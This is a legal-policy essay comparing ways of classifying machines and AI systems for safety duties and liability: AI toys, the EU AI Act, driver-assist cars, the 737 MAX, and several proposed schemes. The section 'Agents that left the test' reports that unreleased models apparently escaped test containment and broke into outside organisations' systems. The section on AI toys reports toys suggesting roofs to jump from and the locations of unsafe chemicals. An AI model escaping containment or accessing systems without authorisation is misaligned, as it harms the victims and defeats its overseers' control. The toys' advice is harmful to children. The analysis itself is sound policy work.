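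OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes the Kumma bear, for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy later changed the bear after an internal safety audit. The first penalty came within days of the findings, from a supplier rather than a toy regulator, and it depended on the supplier's willingness to act. A toymaker that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers has no supplier that can suspend its access.

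Other toys besides the bear had similar problems. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families. When a tester posing as a child asked the toy Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested a roof or a window and added a reminder to be safe. Another toy, Bondu, told a tester where to find unsafe objects or chemicals at home. It recommended asking a grown-up first but did not treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm.

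A test based on capability would have covered these toys, because the advice about matches came from their ability to talk about anything. New York's 2026 test exempts a chatbot that can't respond on subjects outside its purpose. It would have covered all of these toys if they all talked as freely as Kumma, while exempting a toy that can only sing the alphabet.

These toys are also the best case for a category based on human resemblance. Expressing dismay at parting is the kind of emotional language with the best-supported effect on attachment, and the toys' audience is much younger than the adults in the trials. But the resemblance that matters is in the conversation, so a rule about human-looking dolls would have missed the toy rocket and the toy bear. A bear that explained matches in a flat, impersonal voice would also be just as dangerous in a house with matches in it. A category based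 on autonomy would not have helped either, because the toys did little more than reply to whoever was talking to them.

### An AI law without a place for general models

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), the first version of the AI Act, already sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose. In its official summary, the European Parliament credited the proposal with a "single future-proof definition of AI".

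The same general-purpose model may rank job applicants for one customer and write birthday poems for another. Under the proposal, the duties would have fallen on the company that sold a recruitment tool built on the model, even if that company knew little about how the model had been trained or tested.

Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that ChatGPT did not take lawmakers by surprise. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In Uuk's account, ChatGPT only made the gap politically impossible to ignore.

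The Council of the European Union, where the member states negotiate, produced its *Presidency compromise text* in November 2021 under Slovenia's presidency. Uuk describes it as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. The text states that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Uuk's description is generous, because the drafters had seen the gap and proposed to write it into the law.

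The Council reversed its position over the following year. In 2022 the French presidency pressed to treat general-purpose AI separately, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that its providers should have some obligations. The Parliament proposed tiered duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and the two institutions agreed on the present scheme that December. All providers of general-purpose models now have basic duties, such as documentation, though most open-source models are subject to fewer. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

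The 2021 version never became law, so it harmed no one. The EU avoided the mistake in good part because ChatGPT came out while the text could still be changed. If ChatGPT had come out a year after adoption, the EU would have needed a new law to amend it.

Lawmakers eventually based the duties on capability, through the computing threshold and the Commission's power to classify models. Autonomy would have been a poor trigger, since the models of 2021 produced text only when someone asked for it. OpenAI had offered customers a broadly similar model since 2020, but few politicians took notice until it released a version that chatted like a person. Human resemblance would still have been a poor trigger for the duties, because a model that only writes computer code can be as risky as one that chats.

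The Commission's definition of AI could also have overstated the danger of ordinary programs, because it relied partly on a list of techniques that included statistical methods. The Council's 2021 text added a requirement that a system work out how to reach its goals by learning, reasoning or modelling, partly to keep traditional software out.

### Agents that left the test

The same Council text added a sentence excluding AI systems used only for research and development. The final EU AI Act extended this exclusion to research, testing or development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service, but not to testing in real-world conditions. According to a recital, the aim is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

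In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation unreleased models had, without human direction, left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Around the start of September another incident came to light, involving OpenAI's models and a German website, according to MLex (2026).

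The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, it asked how the companies keep models contained during tests.

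Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission has to show that the Act applies before it can fine anyone. The companies' natural defence is that the models had not been released and the activity was a test. They can argue that an accident during a test is still part of the test. On this reading, the exception for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission, because neither company meant to test its model on real organisations.

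One of the two main answers is that the exemption ends when the containment does. Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This is appealing as policy, but as worded, the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market or in service, and a model does not obviously enter service by escaping.

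The other answer is that the models may already have been in service inside the companies. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks there is a case under Article 2 that the Act applies once a system is deployed, internally or externally.

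The internal-use answer seems legally stronger, but it covers less. It would apply to a model that a company's engineers already use for their daily work. It would be much harder to apply to a model that had only been tested, though such a model could be just as good at breaking into other people's systems. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues along these lines that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

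Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption really was so broad. He said the risk "materializes with technological availability", not when the public gets access. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, thinks the Act is inadequate for frontier models in any case, because the AI Office can impose fines but cannot keep a model off the European market. The Commission has the formal power to restrict a model's access to the market, but that has no effect on a model that was never on it.

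A legal category based on autonomy, capability or power to cause harm would have covered these systems. They acted without human direction, they were evidently able to break into other organisations, and the victims' losses depended on what the agents could access. Human resemblance was irrelevant. But the Act already attaches duties to highly capable models, and a better measure of any feature would not have settled the dispute, because the exemption takes the activity outside the Act before any feature is measured.

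The release trigger can also produce false alarms. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's drafters did not allow for the way academics work, and that researchers could be liable for publishing code and models alongside their papers, as they routinely do on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The Act's separate exemption for most free and open-source systems should protect many of them, but not those whose systems have a high-risk use. The Act might still cover a doctoral student who posts a CV-sorting program with a paper, but not a company whose unreleased model has broken into somebody's servers.

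### Why the categories failed

The table gives a rough judgment of how each feature would have done in the six cases.

| Case | What the category turned on | Human resemblance | Autonomy | Capability | Power to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Apparently, a lifelike appearance | Caused the error | No false alarm | No false alarm | No false alarm |
| Level 2 cars | The role the maker gives the driver | Miss | Caught, if judged by what drivers do | Caught | Doesn't separate them from other cars |
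| 737 MAX | The expected severity of a failure | Miss | Caught | Miss, since MCAS did one simple thing | Caught, if Boeing had updated it |
| AI toys | Being a toy | Caught the pleading, missed the matches | Miss | Caught | Caught only if it includes influence over users |
| General-purpose models, 2021 | Intended purpose | Caught chatbots only | Miss | Caught | Hard to judge before use |
| Agents under test | Being on the market or in service | Miss | Caught | Caught | Caught |

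Capability has the best results in the table, but that depends on which cases were chosen. Three of the six concern AI models with unusually broad abilities, and five cases about industrial machines would probably have favoured power to cause harm. The reasons for the failures are more likely than the ranking to apply to other cases.

One reason is that lawmakers tied the category to a single moment, usually the sale, while the danger can arise earlier or change later. A laboratory tests a sample of a talking bear, but the model behind its conversation may run on a server and can change the following week. Tesla can change how a car drives overnight with a software update, and the car's automation level stays the same. In Boeing's case, the category depended on the hazard assessment, and the system became more powerful afterwards. With the agents, the danger came before the moment the law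 had chosen. The new product liability rules handle this better, because a manufacturer remains responsible for as long as it controls the updates.

Makers also strongly influenced which category their machines fell into. Tesla assigned its own automation level, and Boeing proposed its own hazard rating to an agency that had delegated much of the checking. Under the AI Act, the companies decide what they release and what they keep for testing. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion "avoision". They sort a company's options under the Act by whether they involve the Act's scope, its exemptions or its categories. The agents dispute is about an exemption, though there is no sign that either company designed its tests to qualify for it.

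Taking the choice away from makers is hard because they know the machine best. The FAA delegates work to manufacturers' employees partly for that reason, and the review panel on the 737 MAX recommended improving the American certification system rather than replacing it. A more modest remedy is for an outsider to check the one or two assumptions the category depends on. For Boeing, that would have meant putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with a faulty sensor and timing their responses.

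Third, the feature in the rule stopped being a good stand-in for the danger. Small parts and sharp edges were a fair summary of what could be wrong with a teddy bear before teddy bears could talk. Classifying AI systems by intended purpose worked as long as each system did a single job. For Level 2 cars and MCAS, the categories relied on a person to notice the problem and step in. People do this well when a machine fails often and obviously, but badly when it works for months and then fails in a confusing way. A category that relies on a human backstop therefore understates the danger more as machines become more reliable, unless someone measures whether the human still responds.

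Regulators learned of these errors in different ways. American aviation has official crash investigators, and NHTSA had ordered carmakers to send it reports. For toys, the evidence came from a consumer group that had a small budget and tested four products. The agent incidents came to light largely because the companies disclosed them, and if Herbosch is right, EU law may not require companies to disclose future ones.

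## Which basis sorts the same machines best?

The six cases above involved different machines and different rules, so they are a weak basis for ranking the triggers. A fairer comparison applies each trigger to the same eight machines: a scripted humanoid greeter bolted to a lobby floor, a factory arm that repeats a fixed program, a car with Level 2 driver assistance, a driverless taxi, a robot vacuum cleaner, a companion chatbot, a software agent that can make payments, and a home humanoid.

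### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

For this comparison, all of these machines except the greeter and the vacuum cleaner count as seriously dangerous. The arm can crush a worker, either car can kill a pedestrian, the chatbot can harm a vulnerable user, the agent can empty an account, and the humanoid can fall on its owner. A good trigger for safety duties would cover exactly those six machines.

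Each trigger also needs a threshold. For human resemblance, the machine must have a human-like body or hold human-like conversations. For autonomy, it must choose its own actions while nobody supervises it. The autonomy threshold excludes the arm, because an engineer chose every movement in advance; the Level 2 car, because its driver should be watching; and the chatbot, because it only answers the person talking to it.

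A machine counts as having the power to cause harm if it can hit someone with at least 14 joules, the lowest energy that broke a skull in the cadaver experiment described earlier, or if it has access to money or computer systems. This test leaves out influence over users, which an official cannot measure by inspecting the machine.

| Machine | Seriously dangerous? | Human resemblance | Autonomy | Force, speed or access |
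|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid greeter | No | Flag | – | – |
| Factory arm | Yes | – | – | Flag |
| Driver-assist car | Yes | – | – | Flag |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | – | Flag | Flag |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No | – | Flag | – |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | Flag | – | – |
| Payment agent | Yes | – | Flag | Flag |
| Home humanoid | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| **Hits** | | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Misses** | | 4 | 3 | 1 |
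| **False alarms** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Power to cause harm sorts the machines best by a wide margin, but the test favours it. The question was which machines can do serious harm, and this trigger measures the means of doing it. Any one of several features is also enough to meet it, so it has several chances to flag each machine.

The eight machines are also a hand-picked sample, and a different list would give different scores. If we add three machines that are dangerous because of what they say (a toy bear that explains how to light matches, a flirtatious chatbot that encourages self-harm, and a telephone bot that talks pensioners into bad investments), human resemblance and power to cause harm each have five hits out of nine.

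Human resemblance and autonomy also did no better than random selection would on average. Six of the eight machines are dangerous, so a random set of four would include three dangerous ones on average, the same number that autonomy flagged. A random set of three would include 2.25 on average, and human resemblance flagged two. Power to cause harm flagged five machines, all of them dangerous, but a random set of five would match that about 11% of the time (6 of the 56 possible sets).

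### Moving one threshold

Suppose the makers of household robots persuade the legislator to raise the energy threshold from 14 joules to 250. An arm whose moving parts and load weigh 50 kilograms has 100 joules of kinetic energy when it moves at 2 metres per second. A 30-kilogram home humanoid that is 1.6 metres tall releases about 235 joules if it falls over. Both would drop out of the category, although the humanoid's fall releases more than three times the energy that the strongest skull in the experiment absorbed. Power to cause harm would then flag only the two cars and the payment agent, so it would have three hits and three misses, the same as autonomy.

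Autonomy's score is just as sensitive to where the law sets the threshold. If the law also counted machines that act by themselves under supervision, autonomy would flag the Level 2 car and have four hits. With the very low threshold in the EU's AI Act, it would flag all eight machines. That gives six hits, no misses and two false alarms, but it doesn't distinguish any of the machines from the others.

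### Who should pay

The results change if the question is who should pay after an accident. Suppose each machine harms someone while working as its maker intended. EU product liability law may not help, because the machine may not be defective. Should the company that supplies the machine or runs its software pay, or should the person or business using it?

A reasonable test is whether the user had a real chance to prevent the harm. The factory wrote the arm's program and put up the fence, the hotel decided what the greeter does, and the driver was supposed to be watching the road, so the user should pay in those cases. The supplier should pay in the other five. The taxi passenger could do nothing, the vacuum's owner was probably at work, nobody approved the agent's payment, and nobody was supervising the humanoid. The chatbot's user took part in every conversation but did not choose the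 chatbot's words.

| Trigger | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resemblance | 2 (chatbot, home humanoid) | 3 (taxi, vacuum, agent) | 1 (greeter) |
| Autonomy | 4 (taxi, vacuum, agent, home humanoid) | 1 (chatbot) | 0 |
| Force, speed or access | 3 (taxi, agent, home humanoid) | 2 (vacuum, chatbot) | 2 (arm, driver-assist car) |

Autonomy sorts the machines better this time, but the test again favours the better-performing basis, since autonomy is largely a measure of whether a person was in a position to step in. Autonomy wrongly flagged the vacuum cleaner for safety duties but correctly flags it here, because a generally harmless machine can still trip a guest when nobody is watching it.

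English lawyers have reached a similar view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on the system's level of autonomy and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

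The panel treated misuse differently. A developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the developer to be liable. Broad capability can therefore make liability for misuse less likely, although it is a reason for stricter safety duties.

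Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shifts criminal responsibility in steps as cars become more autonomous. A person using Level 2 driver assistance is still the driver. When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives. She loses that protection if the car asks her to take over and the time allowed runs out, or if she tampers with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorised. She also remains responsible for unpaid tolls. A taxi with nobody able to take control needs an authorised feature and a licensed operator to oversee the journey. Using one without them is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if it kills someone.

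Compensation is simpler because the injured pedestrian can claim from the insurer without first working out which person or company was at fault. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a 2018 law requires insurers to compensate the victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, and the 2024 Act adds an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

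The payment agent is a counterexample. In American law, a customer who gives an agent her bank login is generally responsible for the payments it makes, even if it goes beyond what she intended, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). She is responsible because she handed over the login, and the agent's autonomy makes no difference to the bank. With a credit card, she may be able to dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that was not delivered as agreed, but then the shop usually bears the loss.

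The dispute between the customer and the agent's supplier is unsettled. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight that meets all the customer's instructions but leaves her one hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and catch a connection. Under the autonomy test, the supplier should pay because it could have built in a warning and she had no chance to object. The supplier can reply that she chose to delegate the decision, and that customers who merely regret a purchase will blame the agent. Both arguments have some merit, so an autonomy trigger would work better as a presumption than as a fixed rule.

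### Separate triggers for separate duties

Lawmakers could use these results to base safety duties on a machine's power to cause harm, base disclosure duties on its resemblance to humans, and consider its autonomy when deciding who pays. Feng and colleagues support part of this approach, arguing that evaluators should measure an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

The greeter would then have to be identifiable as a machine, but its maker would have no extra safety duties. The vacuum cleaner would need no strict inspection, though its supplier might have to pay when it trips someone. The home humanoid would fall under all three sets of rules.

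If force, speed and access were the only triggers for safety duties, a chatbot's operator would not need a suicide protocol. The law would need another trigger for influence over users, such as California's test of whether a chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. That test is vaguer than a 14-joule threshold, so it leaves some uncertainty about which chatbots it covers.

### Ning and Ding's three tiers

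*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) instead proposes a single classification based on four dimensions: cyber (computing and making decisions without a human), physical (acting on the material world), social (taking part in human relationships) and thinking (setting goals, planning and adapting). It scores a system as minimal, moderate or deep on each dimension, and the pattern of scores puts the system in one of three tiers.

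- *Confined Actors* score at least moderate on one or two dimensions and minimal on the social one. Their makers face stronger product liability and strict safety certification.
- *Socially-Aware Interactors* score at least moderate on three or more dimensions, including the social one. Makers and deployers owe duties of care to users, and the machine gets limited rights, such as protection from arbitrary deactivation.
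- *CPST-Integrated Agents*, named after the initials of the dimensions, score deep on all four and pursue long-term goals. They receive a limited form of legal personhood, similar to a company's.

Ning and Ding give the social dimension "interpretive priority", so a system with at least moderate social integration is a candidate for the middle tier whatever its other scores. They argue that relationships create expectations and dependence that technical safety rules do not deal with. They would also measure how people actually relate to a machine, not only what its maker intended. The protection from deactivation is meant to benefit people, such as an elderly owner who would lose a companion if the manufacturer switched it off for commercial reasons.

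The tiers do not cover every machine. Four dimensions with three possible scores each give 3⁴ = 81 profiles. Under the definitions above, 18 belong in the bottom tier, 39 in the middle and one at the top, leaving 23 in none. Fourteen of these 23 have at least moderate social integration, so the priority rule would presumably move them to the middle tier, although they don't meet that tier's requirement of three dimensions. Ning and Ding also write that no single score determines the tier, so it is unclear how far the priority rule can affect a machine's classification.

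Nine profiles are then left over. Eight score at least moderate on every dimension except the social one. A driverless taxi probably has one of these, because it makes its own decisions, moves through traffic and plans ahead, but forms no relationships. The ninth, which fits the greeter, is minimal on all four dimensions. A factory arm is also hard to classify, because Ning and Ding put industrial arms in the bottom tier on the basis of their physical dimension, but elsewhere use an arm in a fixed workspace as an example of low physical integration.

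Of the other machines, the chatbot and the home humanoid go in the middle tier. The driver-assist car, the vacuum cleaner and a payment agent that deals only with online shops go in the bottom tier. If the middle tier marked the dangerous machines, the scheme would correctly identify two and miss four, the same as human resemblance, but it would not wrongly mark the greeter as dangerous.

Ning and Ding could fairly reply that they don't intend the tiers to measure danger. Their scheme would supplement the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, so a companion robot would still have to meet the ordinary physical safety rules. Social integration makes sense as a trigger for duties that come from relationships, but it is much harder to see why it should have priority in deciding legal personhood. If the purpose of personhood is clear accountability, a trading system with no social ties may need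 it as much as a household companion does, yet it could never reach the top tier. Ning and Ding accept that systems that do not deal with people, including trading algorithms, may need different definitions.

### Classification by type of use

Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, argues for classifying AI systems by their field of use and technical characteristics. Neither autonomy nor the ability to learn is common to everything people call AI, which ranges from language models to industrial robots. The law also has different aims in different fields. It treats medical malpractice differently from traffic accidents, and a uniform rule for AI would blur that distinction.

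Lawmakers would regulate a class of machines only if it needed its own rules. They might want to encourage the use of bionic limbs, limit the liability of doctors who use diagnostic tools, decide who is responsible for a car accident, or prevent trading algorithms from destabilizing markets. Eventually they would go back to regulating medicine, traffic and finance, taking into account the machines people use there.

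This approach could sort all eight machines correctly. Lawmakers could write rules for factory machinery, road vehicles, payment software, care robots and companion apps, and leave out lobby greeters and vacuum cleaners. But they could do so only because they already knew from the list which machines are dangerous. A single class would also be too narrow for the home humanoid, which might lift its owner in the morning, order her groceries at noon and keep her company in the evening.

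Bertolini also proposes that a single operator should pay for harm caused by a high-risk system, meaning whoever controls the system and profits from it. That operator would be strictly liable and could recover money from others in the supply chain. The study's example is a man with a bionic arm who drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Making all the companies jointly liable would be unfair, because some of them may have had nothing to do with the crash. The study compares the case to not knowing whether a hunter died from a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch.

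Autonomy makes such a rule more attractive. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) describes the "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's term for cases where a machine acts in ways its maker could not foresee and its user did not control. The gap exists only if liability depends on fault. Strict liability for the operator removes it, as long as the operator can be found. The difficulty is identifying a single operator. Bertolini criticises the Parliament's 2020 scheme because its definition could include several companies, but Bertolini's alternative of holding both the provider and the deployer liable raises nearly the same problem. Bertolini answers that it would always be possible to tell which of the two was responsible for a particular operation.

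### Vague terms and gaming

Casey and Lemley (2019), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that legislators should define robots, because past definitions have covered things they were not meant to cover. They would rather have courts decide case by case what counts as a robot, using six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they think regulators should write it and expect to replace it soon. In a passage that Schuett quotes, they argue that "what we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior", whether or not the car is a robot.

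Schuett replies that leaving a vague term to the courts only changes who has to make it precise. This argument is strong for safety duties, because a company has to know before it sells a machine whether an inspector must approve it. It is weaker for liability, because a court has to examine the accident anyway and can consider how much supervision the machine had. A vague autonomy trigger may therefore be tolerable in liability law but not in rules on safety approval.

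This objection applies most strongly to Ning and Ding's scheme. Assessors would score social integration using questionnaires about how people perceive a robot and measures of its place in a social network. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores, that the tier boundaries need to be more precise, and that the same robot might score differently in different cultures. For borderline cases, they propose a review involving the regulator, the company and the people affected, which would be fairer than guessing but slow.

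Classes based on use are easier to define, but someone still has to decide whether a product fits. Bertolini objects that no authority formally accepts or rejects a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk under the AI Act, so courts could classify the same system differently. Bertolini recommends an official procedure to settle the classification in advance, and warns against a catch-all category for everything that isn't high-risk, since the Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush.

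Companies can game all three designs. If the law imposed duties on agents that can spend more than €500 a month, a supplier could offer ten agents with limits of €499 each. The remedy is to apply the threshold to the total that a supplier's agents can spend for one customer. Ning and Ding expect "tier gaming", in which a company removes the obvious social cues from a machine that still influences users in subtler ways. They want independent auditors to check how users actually relate to it.

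Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, criminal responsibility depends on whether a feature is authorised, so a company cannot shift that responsibility away from the driver just by calling its feature self-driving. It could still avoid responsibility by labelling a very capable feature as driver assistance, as in the Level 2 cases.

### Cost and machines that change after sale

Separate triggers would probably add little expense for most makers, even though each maker has to check its product against several rules. In the first table, five of the eight machines have one flag each, the taxi and the payment agent have two, and only the home humanoid has all three. A maker of factory arms can see at once that its product does not talk. Any sensible scheme would probably impose the same duties on the humanoid.

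Ning and Ding's scheme would need company assessments, independent audits and a regulator that keeps a register. They would limit this burden by requiring profiles only for systems with the potential for social integration. Somebody must still decide which systems have that potential. The vacuum cleaner may be one of them, since Ning and Ding note that an elderly person can come to treat a cleaning robot as a companion.

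Bertolini admits that separate laws for each field would take more time and money to write, but argues that discussions about a specific object would be shorter and more focused. The AI Act gives reason to doubt that one general law is cheaper. When the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in 2025, it warned that delays in preparing for it could significantly raise companies' costs. But those delays came partly from having to prepare rules for many uses at once, and writing the rules field by field would spread that work out without removing it.

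Machines that change after sale are the hardest test. Suppose one update lets a vacuum cleaner chat, and a later one lets it order detergent with its owner's bank card. Under separate triggers, a rule about who pays applies from the start, disclosure duties begin when it can chat, and safety duties begin when it can spend money. Under Ning and Ding's scheme, it would probably move up a tier when its owner became attached to it, but access to the bank card might not change its tier. In a law organized by use, it could remain a cleaning appliance until someone wrote a new rule or a court classified it as a payment agent too.

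Each design therefore needs a way to reclassify the machine. Ning and Ding would reassess a system after a major update, after an initial period of perhaps twelve months, or when people report that their relationship with it has changed. Such reports are valuable because a cleaning robot can become someone's main companion without any technical change. Under separate triggers, the supplier could check the relevant thresholds with each update, which is easy for bank access and harder for human resemblance.

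Liability can also depend on who supplies the updates. The UK panel thought that providing software updates could support a duty of care on an application's developer, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. For cases where one company builds the robot and another supplies its new software, *Embodied AI* (2025) asks whether the original manufacturer is still at fault when a new model runs on its old hardware. It recommends that lawmakers name a responsible entity, as Britain has done for self-driving cars. If the vacuum cleaner's new software came from another company, that company could become the responsible entity when it installed the update, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for the motors and the battery.

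The thresholds will also need updating. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses letting an expert regulator keep and revise a list of dangerous capabilities. This allows regulators to learn, but the list could still be too rigid for fast-moving technology, and regulators may gradually add capabilities that aren't very dangerous. An energy threshold would need updating less often, because the impact a human skull can withstand does not change, while a limit on an agent's spending or a list of the systems it can enter might need revision every year.
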